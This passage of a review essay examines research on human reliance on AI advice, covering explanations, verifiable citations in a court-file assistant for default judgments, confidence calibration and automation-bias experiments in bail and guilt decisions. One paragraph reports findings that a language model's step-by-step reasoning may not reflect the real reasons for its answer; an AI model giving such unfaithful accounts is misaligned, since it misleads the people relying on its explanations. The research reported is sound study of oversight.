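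Gains and losses balance in the example because the advice is right in exactly half of the disagreements. If it were right in 30 of the 40, and the participant switched to it in an extra tenth of the cases where it was right and an extra tenth of those where it was wrong, she would gain three right answers and lose one. Her accuracy would rise, though she would be no better at recognising bad advice. So when a system is much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more, even a bigger font, will look like a success.

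### A test with a system no better than the person

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that several earlier studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but that in those studies the system did better alone than with a person making the final decision. Three of their examples are below.

| Task | Person alone | System alone | Person with system |
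|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had online workers estimate house prices with the help of statistical models. The researchers varied how many features of a house the model used, and whether participants could see its workings or only its prediction. They measured whether participants could work out what the model would predict, how far participants' own estimates departed from its predictions, and whether participants caught its errors.

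People often call a model "interpretable" without saying whether they mean that users can work out its output or that users can notice when the output is misleading. These are separate abilities. A judge who can work out every Public Safety Assessment score from the public table may still fail to notice a misleading one.

Bansal and colleagues removed the system's advantage by picking questions on which it was about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of the tasks, one using beer reviews and the other Amazon book reviews, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. The system classified 84% of the reviews correctly. The third task used 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), on which the system scored 65% and people in a pilot study scored 67%. In the review tasks, participants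 were told after each answer whether it was right. They earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the system.

Some participants worked alone, some saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, and others saw both along with an explanation. The explanation highlighted the most influential words in the reviews and was a short written argument for the logic questions.

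On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. When they saw the system's recommendation and confidence, they got 89%, more than either they or the system got alone. When they also saw highlighted words, they got 88%, a difference small enough to be chance. Explanations had no significant benefit in the other two tasks either.

The researchers then separated the cases in which the system was right from those in which it was wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects offset each other, as in the invented example, although no real experiment has shown them cancelling so exactly.

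The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the system's mistakes about books unaided, and that seeing these mistakes taught them to rely on it less. They proposed this reason after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If they are right, explanations do the least harm to people who could have caught the error without them.

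Another version of the system also gave reasons for the second most likely answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed less often with its uncertain recommendations, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts the advice still has to find the right answer.

### What newer experiments confirm and revise

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) looks more favourable to explanations at first sight. The system drew on more than one kind of input. It gave participants either a combined recommendation or a separate one for each kind of input, with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for the combined recommendation and 3.8 points for the separate ones.

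Participants rejected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. The results support Bansal's finding that explanations do not make people better at catching errors. They give less support to the finding that explanations make people worse at it, because the decline here was too small to distinguish from zero.

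*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from a system that was wrong half the time. Of these participants, 102 also saw which features of the car had influenced the system's answer. The researchers altered some of the original model's input data to lower its accuracy from 98% to 50%, and they did not tell participants how well they were doing.

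On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one about once in the 12 tasks, and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. Following the system therefore made them less accurate overall, with or without explanations. The explanations had little direct connection with either kind of change. Their correlation was 0.105 with harmful changes, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people, and 0.039 with helpful ones. The experiment is better known for its theory of how explanations cause overreliance, but these figures are only weak evidence that they did so here.

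Raees and Papangelis reach a similar conclusion in their review. They list explanations based on influential features or similar examples among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though they add that researchers have often reported overreliance. Methods that made people think before accepting advice did better.

### How an explanation might mislead people

Matschak and colleagues propose that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, so they check a system less when it gives reasons. They suggest that people also hold the system more responsible for the result and so have less reason to be careful.

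The researchers tested this theory with a questionnaire after the price task. People who found the system clearer also thought it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both opinions were associated with more harmful changes of answer. Among people with the same opinions on competence and responsibility, those who found the system clearer made fewer harmful changes. In the statistical model, the direct effect of clarity on harmful changes was −0.255 and the indirect effect through these opinions was +0.428, for a net effect of +0.173. Clarity may therefore help people inspect the advice while making them less inclined to do so.

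The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they only measured opinions about competence and responsibility, and did so after the task. This is the weak point of the analysis, because someone who had followed the system might call it competent afterwards to justify having done so. The figures for responsibility may also not apply to judges, who sign their decisions and can expect to answer for them, whereas a volunteer loses little by misjudging the price of a car.

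*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* provides some indirect support. People who used the system's explanations more in their decisions reported relying on the system more, whereas people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. This may only mean that sceptics prefer to look at the evidence, but it is still a reason to test advice that points to its sources separately from advice that comes with an explanation of the system's reasoning.

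Another possible cause is information overload, since an explanation gives people more to read. Haag draws on a theory that people perform worse when they have to convert information into a form that suits the task. People given a list of weights, for instance, still have to work out whether to follow the advice. A judge with a few minutes per case would feel this burden more than a volunteer with no caseload. But overload cannot be the whole cause, because Matschak and colleagues kept their explanations short to avoid it, and these still hardly increased the number of helpful changes people made.

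An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the system reached its output. Matschak and colleagues used SHAP, a common method that changes the inputs and records how the output responds. For a complicated model, the result is an approximation and may be incomplete or wrong. Language models pose a further problem because they generate explanations the same way they generate any other text. Atf and Lewis cite work by Turpin, who found that a model's step-by-step reasoning may not reflect the reasons for its answer.

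*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research which found that people tend to believe long written explanations that sound plausible, without closely checking the facts or logic. The paper proposes offering supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, since the main danger then is that the user will ignore good advice.

Bansal's logic questions are a good test of whether explanations can persuade people without faithfully describing the system, although the researchers did not design them for that purpose. No automated method could produce sensible explanations for these questions, so one of the researchers wrote the explanations, condensing a test-preparation book's arguments for the right answers and inventing arguments in the same style for the wrong ones. The explanations had no connection with how the system had chosen its answers, but they still made people more accurate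 when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People's response to an explanation is therefore no evidence that it describes the system truthfully.

The Public Safety Assessment does not have this problem, because the list of points is a complete account of the score. But even a faithful explanation can leave out what the judge needs, such as why the man missed his hearing.

### Whether agreement measures trust at all

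Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to how researchers measure trust. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, but researchers often measure both by counting how often people agree with the system. In the invented example, the participant agrees with the explained advice 84 times, but in 60 of those cases she had already given the same answer before she saw the advice, so those 60 agreements don't show whether she trusts the system.

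Schemmer's measures solve that problem by leaving those cases out. Benk and Sokol's deeper objection, which also applies to these measures, is that researchers can tell whether trust is calibrated only if they know the right answer and the person's goals and options stay fixed. Decision theorists call such a situation a small world. In a large world, people do not know all the options or possible outcomes, and may still be working out what they want.

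Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. A decision-support tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. The advice was right and he followed it, so in an experiment this would count as appropriate reliance. But he might have done better to ask which path was more sheltered, or to wait for the fog to clear.

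The same gap exists in a bail hearing. Whether the man will miss his next hearing is close to a small-world question, but the judge has more to decide. She can detain him, release him with or without conditions, or first ask why he missed the last hearing. A judge could score perfectly on both of Schemmer's measures in a test on predicting failures to appear and still never ask a defendant why he missed a hearing.

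One reply is that researchers should keep studying reliance but need a more exact theory of it. In a 2024 version that Benk and Sokol discuss, Guo and colleagues assign a value to each outcome, work out what a perfectly rational person would decide with the same information, and compare real decisions with that benchmark. Hullman and colleagues argued in 2025 that many experiments do not specify their decision problem well enough to support claims about how people ought to have decided. Benk and Sokol answer that this framework works only once somebody has settled what the problem is, which is often the hardest part. They concede that their own approach, which judges how people decide, also has a difficulty, because hardly anyone would call the hiker's choice a success, however carefully he made it.

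The reply is convincing for experiments such as Bansal's, where each review is either positive or negative and participants only have to decide which. It also works for part of the bail decision, once a court has decided how to weigh missed hearings against needless detentions. A test with planted errors would then show whether judges follow a faulty score. To learn whether judges also ask about what the score leaves out, the court would have to put important information that the tool ignores in the file and see which judges find it.

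## Experiments on advice that the user can check

Most of the explanations in those experiments described how the system had reached its answer. An explanation can instead help the user verify the answer, for example by pointing to the page of a file that gives a disputed date. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help a person and a system together outperform either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer.

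### The argument from verifiability

Suppose a system reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the user can confirm this only by solving the maze herself. If the system also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. In many computer science problems, too, finding a solution takes a very long time but checking a proposed one is quick.

Highlighting the text behind an answer can let the user check it in some tasks but not in others. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born. When the task is to decide whether a film review is positive, however, the system may highlight several admiring phrases from a review that ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights show what influenced the system, but the user still has to read the review to check the answer.

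An explanation of the system's reasoning sometimes exposes a blatant error, for example when a lung cancer model bases its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations seldom help. The system may reach a wrong answer for a plausible reason. It may also reach a correct answer for a bad reason, which tempts the user to reject it.

Advice that is easy to check can be useful even when it is usually wrong. In one example, a person classifies 80% of images correctly and the system only 10%, but she can always tell when the system is right. Out of 100 images, she accepts the system's 10 right answers and classifies the other 90 herself, getting 72 of them right. That gives her 82 correct answers, compared with 80 on her own.

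Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people could not use the explanation to check the system's advice, and the person and system together did no better than the better of the two alone. Four of these 21 concerned pretrial detention or reoffending. In five others, people could use the explanation to check the advice, and the team did better than either alone. In the last three, which include Bansal's review and logic tasks, the team did better than either alone both with and without explanations.

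The pattern has no exceptions, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, after the results were known. Their classification is open to dispute, because they classed the written arguments for answers to Bansal's logic questions as not allowing verification, even though a reader can test such arguments.

### When checking is worth the effort

Effort may explain why those arguments didn't help. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that reading such an argument takes about as much work as answering the question. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit, and accept the advice unchecked when the benefit is too small.

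They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, most of whom had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the system was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path did not measurably change overreliance on small or medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted a benefit on the medium ones. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path followed wrong advice less often. When the system gave the path in words ("left, up, right") instead, the benefit disappeared. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed wrong advice. Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent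 to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

These results fit the theory well, but mazes are an unusually favourable test because every error was visible as a line through a wall. Court files have no equally visible sign of an error.

By the same reasoning, checking is worthwhile when q × d × (L − R) is greater than C, where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the share of errors that a check finds, L is the loss from an undetected error, R is the cost of redoing the work after finding an error, and C is the cost of the check.

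Suppose a court clerk gets advice that is wrong in 10% of cases, and each undetected error adds an hour of work later. Checking a cited page takes one minute and finds 90% of errors, and redoing the review after finding one takes 15 minutes. The check therefore saves an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × (60 − 15), or about four minutes, which is more than the minute it takes. Without a citation, the clerk would have to read the whole file, which takes 15 minutes and saves only six on average, even if it finds every error. A clerk who wanted to save time would therefore accept the advice without checking it.

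Improving the system can make this worse. If the advice is wrong in only 2% of cases, checking it saves the clerk about 49 seconds on average, so the clerk has no reason to do even a one-minute check.

The result also depends on whose loss counts. The clerk loses an hour, but the defendant might lose 40 hours' wages. If the defendant's loss counts, reading the whole file saves 48 minutes on average, even when only 2% of the advice is wrong. In the maze experiment, the person who made the effort also received the bonus, whereas in court the clerk makes the effort and the defendant gets most of the benefit. Even an easy check may therefore take more effort than the clerk is willing to make.

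### Making people think first

Some researchers have tried cognitive forcing, which means making people think harder about advice instead of making the advice easier to check. One method is to make people wait before they see the system's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such methods made people follow wrong advice less often, but also right advice. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

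Fok and Weld write that cognitive forcing generally slows decisions, takes more effort or leaves people less satisfied. A court that let its judges choose the version they preferred might therefore reject the one that worked best. Raees and Papangelis's review found that making people think first did more for appropriate reliance than explanations did, which suggests that these drawbacks may sometimes be worth accepting.

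The two approaches could be combined. Software could require a clerk to open the cited page before accepting a recommendation, which would take a minute instead of the 15 needed for the whole file. Fok and Weld suggest that checkable explanations might make forcing more effective, but they report no experiment that combines the two.

### An assistant that quotes the court file

A defendant who doesn't respond to a debt collection case can lose without a trial, through a default judgment. In California, fewer than 9% of defendants in these cases respond. When the plaintiff is a debt buyer, a company that bought the debt, state law sets requirements for its paperwork. Court staff have a few minutes per case to check about a dozen of these requirements in files that average 55 pages.

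Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 100 default judgments that a California court had granted (*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*). In 37 cases, the court should have made the plaintiff correct the documents first. Four judgments were for too much money, and four more cases had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a debt too old to sue over.

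The researchers, most of them at Stanford, then built the Default Assistant, which checks each requirement against the file. One requirement is that the plaintiff sued within four years of the last payment. The software first converts the scanned file into text and stores each page separately. For each question, a search retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant. A language model, GPT-4.1, then picks out the quotations and tables needed to answer the question.

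Next, the software looks for each quotation in the original file, replaces the model's wording with the exact text, and discards any quotation it cannot find. The model then uses the remaining evidence to write a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites its sources. The user can click a citation to see the original page. Worledge and colleagues chose this order partly because earlier research had found that models make fewer unsupported claims when they select their evidence before writing.

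The matching step ensures that a quotation exists, but not that it supports the conclusion or that the search found every relevant page. If the assistant quotes a payment record from 2021, the user can check the date in seconds, but another page may give a different date.

Negative findings are harder to check. If the assistant says that nothing in the file supports the alleged date, it has no passage to show, so the user has to search the file. Fok and Weld note the same asymmetry in mazes, where a valid path proves there is a way out, but an invalid path does not prove there is none.

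### The trial with law students

Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant on 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's research attorneys. Each student reviewed 12 cases, spending up to 10 minutes on each. The researchers randomly assigned students to work with or without the assistant. Those with the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 5.6%, and 25.9% faster.

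The table gives the results from 217 case reviews in each group. The averages, totals and numbers of defects found are calculated from the published rates.

| Requirement | Accuracy, student alone | Accuracy, assistant alone | Accuracy, student with assistant | Defects found, student alone | Defects found, student with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 86% | 88% | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
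| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% | 14 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 89% | 91% | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Sworn declaration | 96% | 98% | 99% | – | – |
| Request consistent with complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% | 11 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
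| Average or total | 88% | 93% | 93% | 81 of 105 | 87 of 105 |

Students with the assistant did at least as well as the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, which suggests they corrected some of its mistakes. But the two averages differ by only about half a percentage point, and Worledge and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. The trial is much better evidence that the assistant helps students than that students improve on the assistant.

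The study also can't show whether the citations helped, because no group saw the recommendations without them. It compared explained advice with no advice, and in Haag's meta-analysis that comparison produced a far larger effect than comparing explained advice with plain advice. The time savings were 30% to 33% on the four requirements where a reader has to search many pages for specific facts, but only 7% on agreement to the debt, where the evidence is usually in one place. This fits the theory that citations make checking easier, but recommendations without citations might also save the most time where the search is longest.

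Students with the assistant found fewer defects than those without it on two requirements, the debtor's address (two fewer) and the written-off balance (one fewer). These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Overall, students with the assistant found six more defects, but the entire gain came from checking that the request matched the complaint. On the other requirements combined, they found 69 of 86 defects, compared with 70 without the assistant.

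Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from fewer wrongful rejections. On the last payment date, for example, errors fell from about 48 to about 25, but only two of the avoided errors were missed defects. A wrongful rejection delays the debt buyer, while a missed defect can cost the debtor wages. Debtors did benefit in the most serious cases. Students using the assistant rejected 86% of the cases with defects that should have prevented judgment, compared with 79% without it.

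The study lasted four hours and included no court staff, who are more experienced but may have as little as four minutes per case. The court's record also suggests that staff might respond differently than the students did. In a sample of 100 requests, the court had rejected none on any of the grounds the researchers audited, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The students, who had a checklist, rejected many more cases even without the assistant. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that overreliance might develop over weeks or months, and plan a year-long study at the court before any permanent use.

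### When a quotation persuades without proving

Highlighting relevant text can save readers time, even when the highlights weren't designed for checking advice. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students read three legal complaints and answer questions about them. Some saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI highlighting in the complaint itself, and others saw both or neither. Highlighting alone cut the time by about 30% with no loss on the researchers' measures of quality. The summary alone had no effect, and adding it to the highlighting reduced the time saved.

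The highlighting marked the words that had most influenced the model's summary, so it was technically a model explanation, but it also directed readers to parts of the document. Because the researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had judged fit to publish, the study can't show whether highlighting helps readers catch a bad summary.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which players did have to deal with bad answers from AI. It studied 23 experienced players who worked with 16 AI systems over 24 games. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave its final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two systems' answers in hindsight would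 have given 77.6%.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. But Gor and colleagues found that the features that made players trust an explanation differed from those that predicted a right answer. Players favoured explanations that contained quotations or used words similar to the question's, while coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were better signs that the answer was right. Only grounding in evidence was among the strongest predictors of both trust and correctness.

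Players therefore had some reason to prefer answers with evidence, but a quotation could also lead them to trust a wrong answer. This was an observational study of a small group, and systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways. The "evidence" came from the question itself, whereas a court file can independently confirm a date. Still, the result suggests that because the Default Assistant's quotations are always real, they could make a wrong conclusion drawn from them more persuasive.

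### Confidence scores

A system that has no source to show can at least state how likely it is to be right. The trivia systems did this badly, because when they disagreed with players, choosing between their answers based on the systems' confidence worked little better than chance.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more accurate probabilities would change what people do. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve each loan, before and after seeing the system's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

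The researchers gave some participants the original system's probabilities and others a calibrated version. Calibration reduced the average gap between stated and actual rates from about 9 percentage points to under 1 for rain, and from about 6 to under 1 for loans. Participants who saw the calibrated version did not trust the system measurably more than those who saw the original, and their decisions followed its predictions about as closely.

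Prospect theory, an account of how people judge risks, holds that people treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. To compensate, the researchers exaggerated the calibrated probabilities. For example, if people treat 90% as 80%, the system would display 90% when the true figure was 80%. This adjustment did make people's decisions follow the predictions more closely in both experiments, but their stated trust still did not change significantly.

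The adjustment is hard to justify in court because a judge would see a number that the designers knew to be false, and a defence lawyer who compared it with the published rates would find the discrepancy. Also, the main result was that people followed the system more closely, which is an improvement only if its advice is accurate enough to rely on. Honest calibration is still worthwhile because a judge or lawyer can reason correctly from a true figure, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to change decisions by itself.

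### Which legal tasks allow checking

A single document often contains both advice that the user can check and advice that the user can't. A report on the 21-year-old at the bail hearing might combine his PSA scores with a language model's summary and contain these four statements.

| Statement | What a person can check at the hearing | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| He has another charge pending. | The court record of that charge | Whether the record is up to date |
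| He was in hospital on the day of the missed hearing. | The quoted letter from his lawyer | Whether the letter is accurate |
| The file gives no reason for the missed hearing. | Only the whole file | Whether a reason exists outside the file |
| His score for a new arrest is 5 out of 6. | The nine answers and the public point table | Whether he will be arrested |

Citations are most useful for the first two statements, which a reader can confirm or refute by checking one page. They are least useful for the third, because even if a designer listed the pages the system searched, someone would still have to read them to be sure.

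For the fourth, a person can check everything except the prediction. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation cannot show whether a forecast of reoffending is correct, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the person nor the system can observe. A perfect citation for each of the nine answers would prevent clerical errors but would not reduce this uncertainty.

Fok and Weld also think that the usual definition of appropriate reliance doesn't work here. Suppose two defendants have identical records and scores, and a judge releases both on the instrument's advice. If only one returns to court, that release counts as appropriate reliance and the other as overreliance, though the judge had no way to tell the defendants apart. They would instead call reliance appropriate when the system can be expected to do better than the person, given what is known at the time. To apply that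 standard, a court needs to know how accurate its instrument and its judges are on similar cases, and no explanation of a single score can provide that information.

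## Laboratory evidence on automation bias in legal judgement

A judge may follow a faulty score because she let it replace her own reading of the file or because she had no way of knowing it was faulty. Only the first is automation bias. Experiments can tell the two apart because the researcher decides what the file contains and when the advice is wrong.

### From the cockpit to the courtroom

Researchers studied automation bias in pilots and other people who monitor machines long before they studied it in law. They distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong suggestion from the system, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system gives no warning, as when an engine is on fire and no alarm sounds. A judge makes the first kind of error if she detains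 a man because of a miscalculated score, and the second if she never asks about his stay in hospital because the summary left it out.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute such errors to how people divide their attention. Their review found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. On this account, a judge who checks a score carefully on a quiet morning might accept it unchecked on a day with forty hearings.

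*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, which the article likens to negligence, people follow the system without checking readily available evidence that contradicts it, as when a clerk accepts a recommendation without opening the page it cites. In the strong form, they follow the system despite knowing about that evidence, as when the clerk reads the page, sees that the date is wrong and still accepts the recommendation.

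### How to test for it

Researchers can test for automation bias by comparing how often people err when given wrong advice with how often they err on the same cases without advice.

| Condition | Wrong decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No advice | 30 |
| Right advice | 20 |
| Wrong advice | 50 |

Judges given wrong advice make 50 wrong decisions, but they would have made 30 of them unaided, so the advice adds 20 errors. Aided and unaided judgements must be compared on the same cases because a system may fail mostly on cases that people also find hard. If judges working alone got 45 of those cases wrong, the advice would have added only five errors.

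A tool can cause automation bias and still improve decisions overall. In this example, right advice prevents 10 errors per 100 cases and wrong advice adds 20, so the tool reduces total errors only if it is right in more than two thirds of cases. Real risk tools are close to that threshold. The one in an experiment described below was right 68% of the time.

Agreement rates cannot replace a comparison of decisions made with and without a tool. RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalonia, estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Prison staff depart from its assessment in only 3.2% of cases, according to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. That looks like overreliance, but nobody knows what the staff would have decided without the tool.

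Agudo and colleagues cite a 2017 medical study by Lyell and colleagues in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when a decision-support system wrongly indicated that a drug did not suit the patient.

### Anchoring, deference and cover

Even a clear rise in errors under wrong advice has several possible causes. One is anchoring, people's tendency to start from the first figure they hear and adjust too little. A prosecutor's bail request can act as an anchor just as a score can, so anchoring is not specific to machines. To separate anchoring from automation bias, a researcher could give some judges the same wrong figure from a human source. If their errors rose as much, anchoring would explain the result better than trust in automation.

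A judge who follows a tool's advice may also be deferring reasonably, because the tool can be expected to do better than the judge. Fok and Weld would count this as appropriate reliance even if the advice is wrong. It is automation bias only if the judge had access to evidence against the advice and either did not look for it or gave it too little weight.

Finally, a judge may follow advice she doubts because it protects her from blame. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, argues that a violent rearrest does less damage to a bail judge's reputation if the algorithm also favoured release. Such a judge has weighed the advice quite carefully, though partly for her own benefit. Better explanations would not change her behaviour, but assigning responsibility differently might. Anonymous volunteers have no reputation to protect, so the usual online experiments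 reveal little about this motive.

### The experiments of 2019

Two early experiments on bail are often cited for opposite conclusions. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) found that people seldom changed their predictions after seeing a program's. The researchers recruited 103 Americans who had reported serving on a jury and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit a crime within two years, saw the program's prediction, and then answered again. The researchers told them that the program was right for 68% of defendants.

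Participants changed 390 of 5,150 predictions (7.6%). In 3,692 cases they had already agreed with the program, so its advice gave them no reason to change. In the other 1,458, they switched to the program's answer 340 times (23%). The remaining 50 changes went against the advice.

The changes raised accuracy only slightly, from 60.2% to 61.6%, and participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the program every time. Since every prediction was a yes or a no, the rise means that about 230 changes corrected a mistake and about 160 introduced one.

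In a second study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. This feedback did not make them follow the program's advice more, even when the program was mostly right in the early cases. With only 20 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect. In a third study, paying participants for correct predictions did not make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them for following it did.

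In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) found a much stronger influence. They asked 554 online workers to estimate, in steps of 10%, the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Each worker assessed 25 defendants from a sample of 500. Some workers saw only a description of each defendant, and others also saw a risk score from the start.

For each defendant, Green and Chen calculated the score's influence as (t − c) / (r − c), where c is the average estimate of people without the score, t is the average estimate of people with it, and r is the score. For example, if people estimated 40% without the score and 28% with it, and the score was 20%, its influence would be 12/20, or 0.6. The average influence was 0.61, so people gave the score more weight than their own judgement.

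These two results are compatible. On Green and Chen's scale, a move from 40% to 28% counts as a large influence, but it would not change a yes-or-no prediction. Grgić-Hlača's participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

An influence of 0.61 also does not show automation bias, because participants should have given the score more weight than they did. Green and Chen rated each estimate from 0 to 1 by how close it came to the outcome. They also counted false positives, which were defendants who complied with the terms of their release despite an estimated risk of 50% or more.

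| | Average rating | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

In a survey afterwards, 156 participants who had seen the score described how they used it. The ten who followed it completely had the best results. Participants had no reliable sense of when to depart from it. Those who were more confident tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw.

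The score also affected predictions about black and white defendants differently. When the score was higher than the estimate people made without seeing it, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Participants who saw the score also gave estimates above it for 30.0% of black defendants and 22.0% of white ones. Green and Chen traced this second difference largely to criminal records. Participants raised their estimates for defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed hearings, which the black defendants had on average, although the score already accounted for these. An error rate for all defendants combined would not reveal this pattern, so a court that tests its judges should also compare results by defendants' race.

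Neither experiment gave people advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and neither put evidence in the file that contradicted the advice.

### Two experiments with planted errors

Agudo and colleagues asked participants to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty, with help from a fictitious AI system. The researchers chose statements that other volunteers had rated as pointing to guilt or innocence, so they knew which answer the evidence supported. They modelled the procedure on RisCanvi, whose users see the system's assessment before confirming or modifying it.

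The first experiment had 150 participants from Spain, of whom only 12 had any work or study experience in justice. Each participant judged three cases (a homicide, a threat and a trespass), with seven statements per case that all pointed the same way. The system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, while participants could answer "high", "medium" or "low". The system was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, and the researchers did not disclose its accuracy. One group gave their own judgement before confirming or modifying the system's, and the other group did this in reverse order.

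The table gives the results for the third case, in which the advice was wrong. The "medium" row is calculated from the other published figures.

| | Own judgement first (74 people) | Advice first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was right | 49 (66%) | 28 (37%) |
| With the advice on screen: right answer | 32 (43%) | 26 (34%) |
| With the advice on screen: "medium" | 32 (43%) | 35 (46%) |
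| With the advice on screen: same as the wrong advice | 10 (14%) | 15 (20%) |

The first row shows the results of the test described above. People who had not yet seen the advice were wrong in 34% of cases, and people who had just seen wrong advice were wrong in 63%. Wrong advice therefore added 29 errors per 100 decisions, even though every statement in the file contradicted it.

Yet only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the system's answer. Most of those it misled chose "medium". Agudo and colleagues count that as an error because the evidence was one-sided, but it is a fairly reasonable reaction when a system that has just been right twice gives a conflicting answer, particularly if one suspects that it draws on information missing from the file. The experiment is strong evidence that wrong advice weakens correct judgements, but much weaker evidence that people simply adopt a system's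 answer as their own.

Correct advice improved accuracy about as much as incorrect advice reduced it. Among people who saw the advice first, 63% judged both of the earlier cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and gave them nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. They dropped the more ambiguous statements, and participants now rated the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100 (high).

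| Statements pointed to | Advice | Own judgement first | Advice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | Wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Guilt | Wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Innocence | Right | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Guilt | Right | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Wrong advice moved the average judgement by about ten points in the wrong direction, but left it well on the correct side of the scale. The differences under correct advice were too small to distinguish from chance, so the benefit seen in the first experiment did not reappear. This may be because people who start at 18 or 80 on clear evidence have little room to improve.

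### Whether judging first protects people

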